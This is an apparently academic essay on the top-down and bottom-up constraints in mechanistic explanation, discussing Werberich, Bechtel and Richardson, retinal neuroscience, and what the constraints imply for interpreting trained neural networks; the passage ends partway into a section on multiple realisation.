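# Top-down and bottom-up constraints on mechanistic explanation, and what they imply for explaining neural networks

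## Mechanistic explanation, trained networks and the two constraints

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a system does by describing its parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement makes the whole behave as it does. Biologists explain protein synthesis this way, and neuroscientists hope to do the same for memory. Since the 1990s a group of philosophers of science, the new mechanists, has tried to work out what separates a good explanation of this kind from a bad one. Two requirements recur in their work. The explanation has to fit the behaviour researchers set out to explain, and it has to fit what the parts can do.

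Most of that work used cells and brains as examples. Artificial neural networks are a little like organisms, because nobody designed their inner workings in detail. But unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, a researcher can record every number inside a network while it runs, change any of those numbers and run it again.

### What a mechanism is

The new mechanists began with rival definitions of "mechanism", but many have since adopted a deliberately thin one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a version in which a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. One earlier definition required regular operation, which excluded mechanisms that run only once, and another required a function, which excluded mechanisms that serve no purpose. The thin definition drops both requirements.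 It also doesn't require that a part can be altered without disturbing the others, and it allows any degree of near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are stronger than those between them.

In the case of the heart, the phenomenon is that it pumps blood round the body. The parts include the chambers, the valves, the muscle of the walls and the patch of tissue that sets the rhythm. Their activities are contracting, opening and shutting, and firing. Their organisation includes where the valves sit, which way they open and the order in which the chambers squeeze. If the valves were in backwards, the same muscle would drive no blood round the body. Each part has its own mechanism, so one can also ask how a muscle cell contracts, and then how the proteins inside the cell work. These nested mechanisms form levels. A muscle cell's contraction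 is one level below the heart's pumping only because it is a working part of the pumping. Levels of this sort hold only within one mechanism, so there is no fact about whether a heart cell is on the same level as a gear in a clock.

Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and researchers have to decide what that phenomenon's inputs and outputs are, where it starts and ends, and what lies outside it. This decision is called delineation. Werberich (2023), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Constraints in Mechanistic Inquiry*, points out that breathing, stress and bodily movement all affect a beating heart. Running makes the heart beat faster, but a heart also beats in someone lying still, so the legs are background and not part of the mechanism.

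A mechanism differs from a heap because its parts are organised. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts the mass of a sandpile with the workings of a mantle clock. The pile's mass is the sum of the masses of its grains, so swapping two grains doesn't change it, and removing one lowers it by that grain's mass. But the clock would probably stop if two of its wheels were swapped.

"How does it do that?" can also be a question about history. The same encyclopedia uses the example of episodic memory, the recall of events from one's own life. An explanation of how children come to have it describes the growth of certain brain regions and children's interactions with their parents. Philosophers call this kind of explanation etiological. They call an explanation constitutive if it describes the working parts of the system as it is now, such as those involved when a person encodes an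 episodic memory.

A neural network's history is its training. A complete record of training would explain where the network's internal numbers came from, but it might still leave a reader with no idea how those numbers produce an answer. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the workings of trained networks, has mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, leaving much to study about how and why they form. People also draw conclusions about a network's workings from its history without noticing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that because training rewarded a model for predicting the next piece of text, predicting text is all the model does. The training objective does not fully describe the model. How the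 model's internal processes produce good predictions is a constitutive question, and answering it requires examining those processes.

### The two constraints, and other uses of the same words

The top-down constraint requires that the mechanism described in an account produce the phenomenon as researchers have defined it. The bottom-up constraint requires that the system's actual parts, arranged as they are, be capable of the activities the account attributes to them.

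An explanation of the heart that includes the chambers and muscle but leaves out the valves describes real parts doing things they can do. A pump built to that description would push blood backwards as well as forwards, so the explanation fails the top-down constraint. A spinning rotor would produce the right flow, and some mechanical heart pumps use one. But nothing in a human heart can spin, so an explanation that relies on a rotor fails the bottom-up constraint.

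"Top-down" and "bottom-up" have other established uses that are easily confused with the ones here. In *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience*, Zednik applies the terms to research strategies. A top-down researcher starts from a description of behaviour and reasons towards the brain, while a bottom-up researcher starts from measurements of the brain and reasons towards behaviour. The constraints discussed here are conditions on the finished account and apply wherever the research started, so a researcher who begins with behaviour must still identify parts capable of producing it.

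"Top-down" and "bottom-up" can also describe the direction of causation, with a whole acting on its parts or the parts acting on the whole. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, think this usage is misleading because causes and effects must be distinct, and a mechanism is not distinct from its components. On their analysis, when a whole seems to act on its parts, there is only ordinary causation within one level, together with the fact that the parts constitute the whole. One can therefore accept the two constraints without accepting causes that run between levels.

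*Mechanisms and Downward Causation* applies the terms "bottom-up" and "top-down" to experiments. A bottom-up experiment changes a part and observes the whole, while a top-down experiment changes what the whole is doing and observes a part. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering*, Dennett (1994) applies "top-down" to models of perception, where it refers to the influence of expectation on how a system interprets its input. His example is a speech-recognition program that its makers had connected to a chess game for a demonstration in which a general was to play white. When the general cleared his throat, the program registered the sound as "Pawn to King-4".

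### Marr's three levels

Much of the argument about the constraints uses a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which to study any system that processes information. The computational level covers what function the system computes and why that function suits its surroundings. The algorithmic level covers the steps that compute the function, and the implementational level covers the physical structures that carry out those steps.

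*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) uses one grammatical example to illustrate all three levels. At the computational level, the claim is that a language model completes sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that the model first locates the subject of the sentence, then identifies whether the subject is singular or plural, then finds the matching verb form. At the implementational level, the claim is that a particular set of neurons encodes the subject's number.

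Many different algorithms compute the same function, so a correct computational-level description of a system doesn't determine which algorithm the system uses. Zednik stresses how easy this is to forget. Researchers who find an elegant mathematical description of some behaviour tend to assume that the brain uses the same mathematics, though behavioural evidence alone gives them no reason to.

Marr's levels are different questions about the same thing, whereas the levels of a mechanism are wholes and their parts. One can ask all three of Marr's questions about a whole brain, and again about a single region of it.

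Applying the scheme to a trained network takes work. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that anyone who has not yet interpreted the network can fill in the levels only trivially: the representations are lists of numbers, and the algorithm is the arithmetic the network performs from input to output. These answers are correct, but they don't show whether the network locates the subject before it selects a verb.

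### Inside a trained transformer

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes a language model, a network that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible continuation, from a language model system, which is software that contains such a network. By the paper's definition, mechanistic interpretability explains the model, not the rest of the system, such as the software a chatbot uses to search the web.

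A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes on the outcome. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error. For a language model, this is the error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The weights are comparable to anatomy and normally stay fixed after training. The activations, which are the numbers the units produce for a given input, are comparable to physiology and change from input to input.

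A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and then revises that vector layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For every token, an attention head mixes in information from other tokens, weighted by their relevance. This is how, in Millière and Buckner's example, a model can connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The MLP transforms the vector at each position. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that attention heads take in the current position and all earlier ones, while MLPs take in only the current one.

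Neither sort of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call the running total at a position the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats the stream at any layer as the starting vector plus everything that components have added up to that point. Leaving aside a rescaling step, that comes to

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

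where $h^{(0)}$ is the vector for the input token, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. A final step converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that because the contributions add up, the output of one component can affect any component downstream, not only those in the next layer. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a simple case, in which a head in the first layer writes a result into the stream and a head in the second layer reads it and writes a further result for later layers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers billions of candidate connections between components that write and components that read.

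Although the formula is a sum, a transformer is not an aggregate like the sandpile, because what a later component adds depends on what is already in the stream. Swapping an early layer with a late one therefore changes the terms of the sum. Researchers who look for mechanisms in transformers usually look for circuits or features. Circuits are subsets of components and connections that they hold responsible for a behaviour, and features are patterns of activation that they take to represent some property.

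Researchers test such proposals by intervening. In an ablation, they remove a component's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value such as its average over many inputs, and observe the effect on the output. Neuroscientists do something similar when they study the effects of lesions. Millière and Buckner cite a similar experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activations, which made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects. This drop in performance is evidence that the model's choice of verb depended on the information, whereas reading the number off the activations would have shown only that the information was present.

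An interchange intervention, often called activation patching, can be more specific than ablation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from the other. Suppose the inputs are "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". A competent model will favour "are" after the first and "is" after the second. If copying a single state from the singular run into the plural run turns "are" into "is" without changing the model's other predictions, that state very likely carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. Ablating the state would have shown that it mattered for the verb, but not what information it carried.

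### Chip, programmed architecture and learned organisation

To apply the bottom-up constraint to a network, one has to know what its relevant parts are. These seem to belong at Marr's implementational level, but writers use that level for very different things. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, it covers physical realisation, as when a laptop runs a Python program or a person sorts index cards by hand. On that reading, a network's implementation is the chip that runs it. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* reports an analysis by Hamrick and Mohamed in which the implementation consists of software choices, such as the network's design and training settings. In *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks*, it is the set of neurons that encodes whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, a role that no programmer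 assigned to them.

The chip can mostly drop out. The same weights give the same outputs on different hardware, apart from small rounding differences, so facts about silicon exclude hardly any account of how a network arrives at its verbs. (They may matter a good deal more to someone asking whether a machine is conscious.)

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) list what engineers typically fix before training: the number of layers, the number of units in each, the functions the units apply, the connections between them, the measure of error and the learning procedure. The layers, units and connections, with the order of computation they impose, remain in the finished network and form its programmed architecture. Training then produces a functional structure within this architecture, called the learned organisation. In the image classifier InceptionV1,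 for instance, Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of neurons across five layers that detects curves, though nobody had programmed a curve detector. Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, even though the networks are artefacts.

The same programmed architecture can hold very different organisations. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) is a guide to writing algorithms into a transformer by hand. If each layer stores its results in its own slots of the residual stream, the transformer resembles a simple program in which every line can look up the results of earlier lines. Training the same layers and connections on a large body of text produces a network whose organisation nobody chose and which may be much less tidy.

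The programmed architecture limits every network of a given design, whatever its training. In a typical language model, for example, information cannot pass from later words back to earlier ones. The learned organisation is what a particular network does within those limits, and finding it takes experiments on that network. Whether the bottom-up constraint excludes a proposed explanation therefore depends on the architecture and the learned organisation, and hardly ever on the chip. These two do not map neatly onto Marr's levels. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) remarks that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. In the learned organisation, for example, neurons that encode whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural are both a step in a procedure and the thing that carries it out.

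So far, networks have been the thing to explain, but researchers also build them to explain other systems, and then the relevant parts are those of the other system. Zednik describes work by Izquierdo and Beer on how the worm *C. elegans* finds its way to the source of a chemical. They started from the complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system, cut it down to the neurons most likely to matter, and evolved the remaining settings in simulation until a simulated worm could reach the source. A network with different parts might have steered just as well, but it would have explained the worm poorly. Arguments about human thought draw on language models more loosely. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that much behaviour psychologists had counted as evidence for symbolic algorithms in the mind is weaker evidence than it seemed, because neural networks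 now behave similarly.

Zednik reports that researchers generally consider deep networks biologically implausible because of how they learn. That counts against them as models of the cortex, but it has no bearing on whether an account of what a trained network itself does is correct.

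## The view that both constraints are needed and each corrects the other

The two constraints go back to *Discovering Complexity* (1993, reissued by MIT Press in 2010), in which the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson examine how life scientists find mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as the book in which ideas scattered across philosophy, theoretical biology and artificial intelligence began to form a single view of mechanisms.

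Bechtel and Richardson examine two research strategies, decomposition and localisation. Decomposition means distinguishing a system's components, both by what they do and by how they are built. Localisation means assigning a particular function to a particular structure. Both strategies can go wrong. Bechtel and Richardson discuss phrenologists, who gave each mental faculty its own patch of the brain, under direct localisation, in which a researcher looks for one place that does a whole job. The constraints belong to complex localisation, a more cautious strategy in which the researcher splits the job into sub-tasks and assigns these to different components. Knowledge of the job and of the components constrains this split, because the sub-tasks must make sense as parts of the job and the components must be able to perform them.

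Sometimes the components cannot do the job as researchers have described it, and the researchers may then change the description. Bechtel and Richardson call this reconstituting the phenomena. Correction can therefore run both ways, because the phenomenon excludes some proposed mechanisms and findings about parts can lead researchers to redescribe the phenomenon. Werberich defends this view and uses it to argue that mechanisms are real, even though people decide what the mechanisms are supposed to explain.

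### Patterns and the argument against realism

A realist about mechanisms thinks that they exist whether or not anyone studies them. Delineation is a problem for this view because researchers can delineate the same system in several ways, three of which Werberich describes. They can pick out the system's causal role, which for the heart is pumping blood through the vessels. They can pick out what it contributes to survival, which for the heart is helping cells exchange gases with the lungs. Or they can describe a computation, a rule that maps inputs to outputs.

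All of these descriptions, even the computational one, draw on the system's surroundings. Marr's account of vision includes a mathematical function by which the retina detects edges. The function detects edges only because sharp changes in reflected light tend to occur at the boundaries of objects in our world. If those changes were unrelated to object boundaries, the same cells could do the same arithmetic without detecting edges.

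Werberich follows several philosophers in thinking that delineating a phenomenon means recognising a pattern. He takes this notion from Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns*, where a pattern is a way of compressing information by leaving out detail. Suppose a computer has to reproduce van Gogh's *Starry Night*. One program could list the colour of every pixel. Another could use one function for the arrangement of the stars and another for the layout of the village. The second program would be much shorter, but its copy would be recognisable rather than perfect. Whether the imperfections matter depends on what the copy is for.

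The philosopher John Haugeland distinguished two aspects of a pattern. It is an orderly, non-random arrangement, and it is a candidate for recognition. Werberich requires both, so there has to be order in the system and somebody has to be able to pick it out. He then sets out an objection to realism, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Mechanistic inquiry explains a phenomenon by describing the mechanism responsible for it, so how researchers delineate the mechanism depends on how they characterise the phenomenon.
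2. Characterising a phenomenon is a matter of recognising a pattern.
3. Which patterns someone detects depends on that person's perspective.
4. How researchers delineate phenomena, and therefore mechanisms, depends on their perspective.
5. If so, mechanisms do not exist independently of a perspective, and are best seen as useful tools for some research project.

Werberich rejects the last step. He grants that researchers' interests affect where they draw a mechanism's boundaries, but denies that this makes the mechanism a mere tool. He appeals to organisational emergence, an idea he takes from Carl Craver and Mark Povich. A phenomenon is organisationally emergent if it depends on how the parts interact as well as on what each part is like. In a stadium wave, spectators stand up, raise their arms and sit down, and there is a wave only if they do so in succession. Werberich contrasts this with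 a reductionist's view of room temperature as the average kinetic energy of the molecules, however they are arranged. Emergence in this sense doesn't imply that the wave has powers that the spectators and their timing can't explain.

If a phenomenon depends on how its parts are organised, researchers have to find out what that organisation is, and they may discover that it cannot produce the phenomenon they described. Suppose someone reports that a wave went round a stadium in a tenth of a second and that each spectator waited to see a neighbour stand. People cannot react that fast, so at least one of the reports is false, whatever the observer's interests.

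This is a good answer to the objection, though it depends less on organisational emergence than Werberich suggests. He rejects an inference from how researchers mark out mechanisms to whether mechanisms exist. Those are separate questions. A doctor with a stethoscope may want to explain the sounds of the heart, while a surgeon wants to explain its pumping. They will describe partly different mechanisms, but either of them can be wrong about what the valves do. The same reasoning applies where organisation doesn't matter, as with the mass of a sandpile, which doesn't depend on anyone's perspective. Organisational emergence adds a reason to study the arrangement as well as the separate parts, and so a reason to think that descriptions of the whole contribute to the explanation.

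### Ontic and epistemic aims

Werberich connects the constraints with an older dispute about what an explanation is. In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon contrasted his own "ontic" view with Carl Hempel's "epistemic" view. Hempel held that an explanation was an argument whose conclusion described the thing to be explained, while Salmon held that it showed how that thing fitted into the regularities of the world. Among the new mechanists, Bechtel has taken an epistemic view, on which explaining is something people do to improve their knowledge, and Craver has taken an ontic view, on which the mechanism itself explains the phenomenon.

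Phyllis Illari argued in 2013 that the dispute had become one about which of two aims comes first, and that neither does. A successful mechanistic explanation has to describe the entities, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon, and it has to be a model that scientists can understand, manipulate and communicate. Lena Kästner and Philipp Haueis reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by thinking about patterns. They wrote that characterising a phenomenon means capturing "what is salient from above", while a mechanistic explanation must also specify "what makes the pattern persist from below". To do that, researchers need measurements and manipulations that track the parts, which limits the methods they can use. For example, a brain scanner that takes one reading a second cannot follow nerve impulses that last a thousandth of a second.

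Werberich treats the ontic requirements as bottom-up constraints and the epistemic ones as top-down constraints, but the match is only approximate. The account of the heart that omits the valves fails the top-down constraint, yet whether a heart without valves would pump blood in one direction doesn't depend on what researchers want to know. Illari's epistemic aim also includes making explanations understandable, which neither constraint requires.

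### Three phenomena that researchers redrew

Werberich uses three cases, from genetics, psychology and the theory of computation, to argue that findings about a mechanism's parts can correct the description of the phenomenon it explains. The cases vary in strength.

The genetic case comes from Bechtel and Richardson. Classical Mendelian genetics treated genes as determining an organism's characteristics on their own. As exceptions accumulated, geneticists came to ask how genes produce biochemical changes that may lead to a characteristic, and they restated the phenomenon in terms of probabilities. Redefining the phenomenon in this way was fruitful. But some of the exceptions were facts about inheritance itself, such as traits that offspring inherited together more often than Mendel's rules predict. Geneticists therefore corrected the phenomenon partly by observing it more closely, and only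 partly by studying its components.

The psychological case concerns when a decision ends, which common sense would put at the moment of choice. Biderman and Shohamy (2021), in *Memory and decision making interact to shape the value of unchosen options*, asked people to act as art dealers. Participants chose the painting in each pair that they thought would make more money at auction and wrote down their reasons. After making all their choices, they learned which of the chosen paintings had brought a gain, but nothing about the rejected ones. Then they chose again, sometimes between two paintings they had picked and sometimes between two they had rejected, with a bonus for choosing the more valuable one.

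The main experiment had 235 participants and preregistered hypotheses. When both paintings were earlier choices, 92% of the time participants picked the one that had brought a gain. When both were rejected paintings, only 43% of the time did they pick the one whose partner had brought a gain, though one might expect 50%, since they knew nothing about how either had sold. They leaned towards the painting whose partner had brought a loss, as if that loss counted in its favour.

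Their explicit estimates followed the same pattern. They judged that a rejected painting had made a gain in 39% of cases where its partner had, and in 54% of cases where its partner had not. Only 22 of the 235 participants reported assuming that each pair contained one winner, which could also produce this pattern, and excluding them raised the 43% only to 45%. The pattern appeared in all five of the study's experiments, which had 612 participants in total.

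Biderman and Shohamy think that deliberating over two options links them in memory, so that what people later learn about one affects the value they assign to the other. A surprise memory test at the end partly supports this. Participants who better remembered which paintings had appeared together showed a larger bias. Individual participants also remembered pairs better when they had given the two paintings opposite values (75% correct, against 68% when the values were the same).

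Werberich takes this to show that the system responsible for a decision is still active after the choice, so researchers should move the point at which the phenomenon ends. The experiment gives only limited support for this conclusion. It measured behaviour and recorded nothing from the brain, so the researchers inferred the "part" in question, memory, from test scores. The evidence connecting memory to the bias is correlational. The bias score compared with memory was the gap between a participant's results on chosen and on rejected paintings, so someone who paid close attention to the auction results could do well on both measures. In a further experiment with 96 participants, showing pairs six times instead of twice improved memory for them without changing the bias towards rejected paintings.

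Even if memory is responsible, one can still say that the decision ends with the choice and that later learning uses a memory left by the decision. In their commentary on the experiment, *Why unchosen options linger in our minds*, Bavard and Palminteri (2021) present the result as a finding about how people learn from the consequences of their actions. *Computational mechanisms underlying latent value updating of unchosen actions* likewise examines how people might wrongly update the value of an action they did not take. The finding gives researchers a reason to study choice and learning together, but they don't have to redraw the boundary between the two.

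Werberich's remaining case is the move from serial to parallel models of cognition. Early computational theories, which he traces to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, described thinking as a series of steps, like those of a digital computer. (Tracing the serial view to McCulloch and Pitts is surprising, since their paper was about networks of idealised neurons.) The brain turned out to be badly suited to serial computation, so researchers changed the description to fit its aptitude for parallel and distributed processing. It is doubtful that this changed the phenomenon, except for people who had defined cognition as serial computation. When someone recognises a face, the thing to explain is the recognition, and whether the brain does it serially or in parallel is part of the explanation. Facts about neurons ruled out one kind of explanation, which is how the bottom-up constraint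 usually works.

### A retinal cell whose mechanism lies partly outside it

Findings about parts can also make it unclear which thing has the phenomenon. Starburst amacrine cells are retinal neurons whose dendrites (branches) spread out in all directions from the cell body. Each dendrite responds mainly to motion from the cell body towards the dendrite's tip, and acts independently of the cell's other dendrites. In *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain*, Anderson argues that the standard account of mechanisms cannot properly describe how a dendrite does this.

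The dendrite's input comes from bipolar cells, which are not selective for direction. Neighbouring bipolar cells connect to neighbouring points on the dendrite, so light moving outwards excites one point after another and the excitation builds up towards the tip, where the dendrite releases its transmitters. Light moving inwards also produces some build-up, so this arrangement isn't enough to make the dendrite selective. The dendrites of neighbouring starburst cells also inhibit it. Excitation rises and fades quickly, while inhibition starts late and lasts longer. When the light moves inwards, inhibition from a neighbour arrives first and suppresses the response, but when the light moves outwards, the inhibition arrives too late. Calcium channels in the dendrite's membrane then amplify the outward signal.

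The calcium channels are parts of the dendrite, but the neighbouring starburst cells are not, and the whole mechanism is much larger than the dendrite. Anderson therefore distinguishes the system that shows a phenomenon from the mechanism responsible for it. The two only partly overlap in the retina, whereas the parts that make a car accelerate, such as the engine and accelerator pedal, are all parts of the car.

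To describe such cases, Anderson introduces the term "enabling constraint". An entity or mechanism is an enabling constraint on a functional system if it changes the relative probabilities of the outcomes of the system's processing. It may be at the same level as the system or a different one. The constraint here is a relation between things such as cells, not a condition on explanations. It produces a function by limiting what the system would otherwise do, whereas a constraint such as handcuffs only takes an ability away. Anderson's clearest example is the direction-selective ganglion cell in the retina, which receives signals from starburst cells and seems to have no machinery of its own for telling directions apart. Starburst dendrites suppress its response to motion in one direction. Without starburst cells, ganglion cells can still fire but no longer distinguish between directions.

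Kohler, in *Carving the Brain at its Joints*, replies that researchers should redefine the phenomenon, as Bechtel and Richardson recommend. Neuroscientists first attributed direction selectivity to the dendrite, but they have since learned how much it depends on other cells. Kohler argues that they should now attribute it to the network, so that every part of the mechanism is again inside the system. He cites a 2014 study of the mouse retina, in which Kim and colleagues found that one type of bipolar cell connects mainly near the starburst cell's body and another mainly farther out, and that the inner type responds at least 50 milliseconds later. Light moving outwards reaches the slow inputs before the fast ones, so their signals reinforce each other. Kim and colleagues' computational model includes both types of input with their delays, and Kohler concludes that no component of it is direction-selective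 on its own. He adds that Craver and Bechtel already offer a way to analyse any apparent influence between levels.

Anderson had anticipated the proposal. His best argument against it is that the network as a whole does not favour any direction, because the same cells make one dendrite respond to rightward motion and a dendrite of a neighbouring cell respond to leftward motion. He also points to experiments in which a dendrite remained direction-selective after researchers chemically blocked inhibition. The dendrite itself seems clearly selective in that condition, and it would be odd to say that it stops being selective when a helpful input is restored.

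Replying to Kohler in *Functional Attributions and Functional Architecture*, Anderson concedes that redrawing the phenomenon is possible and that his own extension is "strictly speaking unnecessary". But he objects that redrawing makes the systems that have functions larger and more diffuse, and that it protects the standard account by stipulation. He notes that Kim and colleagues themselves attribute direction selectivity to the dendrite while tracing its origin to the wider circuit. He suspects that people's preference between the two approaches will depend on whether they expect the brain to be nearly decomposable.

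Anderson has the stronger argument. A neuroscientist explaining why a particular ganglion cell ignores rightward motion needs to know which dendrites connect to it and what each responds to, and describing the whole network as direction-selective leaves that information out. But Anderson and Kohler do not seem to disagree about what any of the cells does. Findings about the parts showed that the mechanism extends beyond the dendrite, but did not settle whether the phenomenon should also be defined more broadly.

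In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, Bechtel (2017) admits that he and Craver had not specified when a set of entities makes up a higher-level mechanism. He proposes to identify mechanisms with modules, which are groups of nodes in a network diagram that are densely connected with one another. With a criterion like this, neuroscientists could identify a retinal circuit as one mechanism from its wiring, but they would still have to decide whether direction selectivity belongs to the circuit or to the dendrite.

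Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, doubt that the framework covers all of neuroscience. They argue that decomposition and localisation define mechanistic explanation, and that systems neuroscience contains explanations that violate both. If so, either the concept of a mechanism must be broadened or some good explanations are not mechanistic. If an explanation assigned no roles to particular parts, the bottom-up constraint would have little to test.

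### Perspective, precedence and sufficiency

Werberich describes bottom-up constraints as a realist counterweight to the interests that enter from above. But researchers study parts from a perspective too. They choose which instruments to use and how finely to divide the system, and in the retina they could treat the cell, the dendrite or the single connection as the part. What a part does is also a phenomenon with a mechanism one level down, so on Werberich's own account it is a pattern that can only be recognised from a perspective. If dependence on a perspective made phenomena unreal, what the parts do would be unreal too.

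A simpler argument still supports Werberich's conclusion. Researchers choose what to measure, but the result can contradict their expectations. Biderman and Shohamy, for example, expected a figure below 50% for rejected paintings but could have got 57%. A result is also more trustworthy when several methods with different weaknesses produce it. These points support realism about particular claims, such as that starburst cells inhibit their neighbours. They don't support the idea that there is one correct way to divide the retina into mechanisms, but Werberich doesn't need that idea, since he accepts that different ways of dividing one system can be compatible.

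The idea that each constraint corrects the other has a more serious gap, because a mismatch between a mechanism and a phenomenon doesn't by itself show which one researchers should change. Werberich says that they must discard a mechanism that fails to implement the function associated with the phenomenon, but that they may also revise the phenomenon to fit the evidence about the mechanism. Scientists do both, and he gives no rule for choosing between them.

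Without a rule for when a phenomenon may be redefined, the top-down constraint could become empty. Someone whose account of the heart left out the valves could claim that the phenomenon was only the squeezing of blood, not its flow in one direction. That would be illegitimate, because blood does flow in one direction and the new definition would leave that fact unexplained. A reasonable minimum is that researchers who redefine a phenomenon should still cover the observations that started the inquiry, or explain why they were misleading. Modern genetics easily meets this standard because it accounts for both the ratios Mendel found and the exceptions to them.

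Werberich also claims that the constraints are "individually necessary, and jointly sufficient" for a proper mechanistic explanation. His arguments support necessity, since an account whose mechanism wouldn't produce the phenomenon explains something else, and an account that attributes to parts activities they can't perform is false. Sufficiency is a much stronger claim, and he hardly argues for it.

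Breathing is a counterexample, at least if the bottom-up constraint requires only that the parts be able to do what the account attributes to them. People with a paralysed diaphragm can breathe using the muscles of the ribs and neck. An account of ordinary quiet breathing that mentioned only those muscles would therefore describe real parts doing something they can do, which would produce the right phenomenon. It would still be wrong about most people, who breathe mainly with the diaphragm. Werberich seems to recognise the difference when he says that experiments must identify which of the possible configurations a system implements. Much of the philosophical work on such experiments concerns mutual manipulability, the idea that changing a component should change the phenomenon and vice versa.

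One could repair the claim by strengthening the bottom-up constraint to require that the parts really do what the account says. Even then, the trivial description of a network as arithmetic on lists of numbers, written out in full, would satisfy both constraints and be useless. Illari's demand for a model that scientists can understand is therefore an additional requirement, and with trained networks it is often the hardest to meet.

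### Applying this kind of inquiry to AI

In a paper with Barnaby Crook, Kästner applied the approach she had developed with Haueis to artificial intelligence. Kästner and Crook observe that most work on explaining AI has tried to fit particular methods to particular users and situations. LIME, for instance, builds a simple model that shows which features of an input mattered most to one classification. They think such methods are useful but do not reveal how the system works as a whole.

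Their example is CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the important part of the image would not explain why CLIP relied on it. Goh and colleagues found neurons inside the network that respond both to images and to text. This finding made the mistake understandable and allowed researchers to predict how CLIP would respond to other written labels.

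Kästner and Crook recommend decomposition and localisation, the strategies that Bechtel and Richardson found in biology, and add recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from what one has learned about it. They illustrate these strategies with the study of InceptionV1's curve detectors. Olah and colleagues first generated an artificial image for each neuron in the early layers that activated it as strongly as possible, and used these images to sort the neurons into families, such as those that respond to lines or to contrasts of colour. Then they traced the connections of the curve neurons back towards the input. Early neurons detect simple stripe-like patterns, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the curve neurons combine those in turn. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but the researchers could describe its algorithm in a few sentences.

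The neurons might have been responding to certain familiar curved objects and not to curves in general, so the researchers checked the phenomenon by testing the neurons with artificial curves. The response did not depend on colour or on whether the shape was filled in. For the recomposition, one of the researchers set the weights of a curve detector by hand, giving it the same structure, and its responses were very similar to those of the trained neurons. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test of the explanation. It bears on both constraints because it shows that parts arranged in this way can detect curves. But similar responses could in principle come from different internal steps, so the test is persuasive mainly because the researchers took their design from the connections in the trained network.

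Kästner and Crook argue that biology is a useful model for research on neural networks, even though neuroscientists understand little about the brain, because networks are easier to study. Researchers have full access to a network's insides, know what data it was trained on, and can build new networks that are easier to analyse. Kästner and Crook think even a model as large as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, can be studied, because the same patterns recur many times within a network and nobody has to examine the parameters one at a time. If scientists lack the concepts to describe what they find, they can invent new ones, as biologists have often done.

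They also consider whether researchers can keep up as companies build new systems. They hope that findings will carry over from one model to another, partly because developers are settling on similar architectures and partly because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently may come to work in similar ways. They concede that no amount of knowledge about a network will let researchers predict everything that happens once people use it.

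The most important objection to the bottom-up constraint is that neural networks may not divide into components with different jobs. Kästner and Crook don't expect the jobs to correspond to single neurons or layers. They think networks can be more or less decomposable, and that researchers can discover how decomposable a network is only by trying to decompose it. They take the curve circuit as a sign that networks are decomposable enough. But InceptionV1 may be a favourable case. Its designers built it from small filters that slide across an image, in layers that combine simple features into more complex ones, which suits objects made up of edges and shapes. Researchers have no comparable hint from a language model's architecture about where to look for the steps by which it matches a verb to its subject.

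## The view that an account of function can stand without the architecture

If a network's parts are hard to find, one might try to explain the network without them. Many philosophers of psychology think that an account of what a system does, and of the simpler operations by which it does it, can be a complete explanation even if it leaves open what carries out those operations. They keep the top-down constraint but greatly relax the bottom-up one.

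### Multiple realisation and functional analysis

The view draws on multiple realisation, in which systems with different internal structures carry out the same function. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain cannot be a particular physical state of the brain, because an octopus can presumably feel pain and its nervous system is very unlike ours. He proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by its causes and its effects on behaviour and other mental states. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences above physics, using examples such as Gresham's law in economics, the principle that bad money drives out good. Coins, banknotes and cheques have no interesting physical property in common, so a translation of the law into physics would be a long list of unrelated objects and would lose the generalisation that made the law useful.

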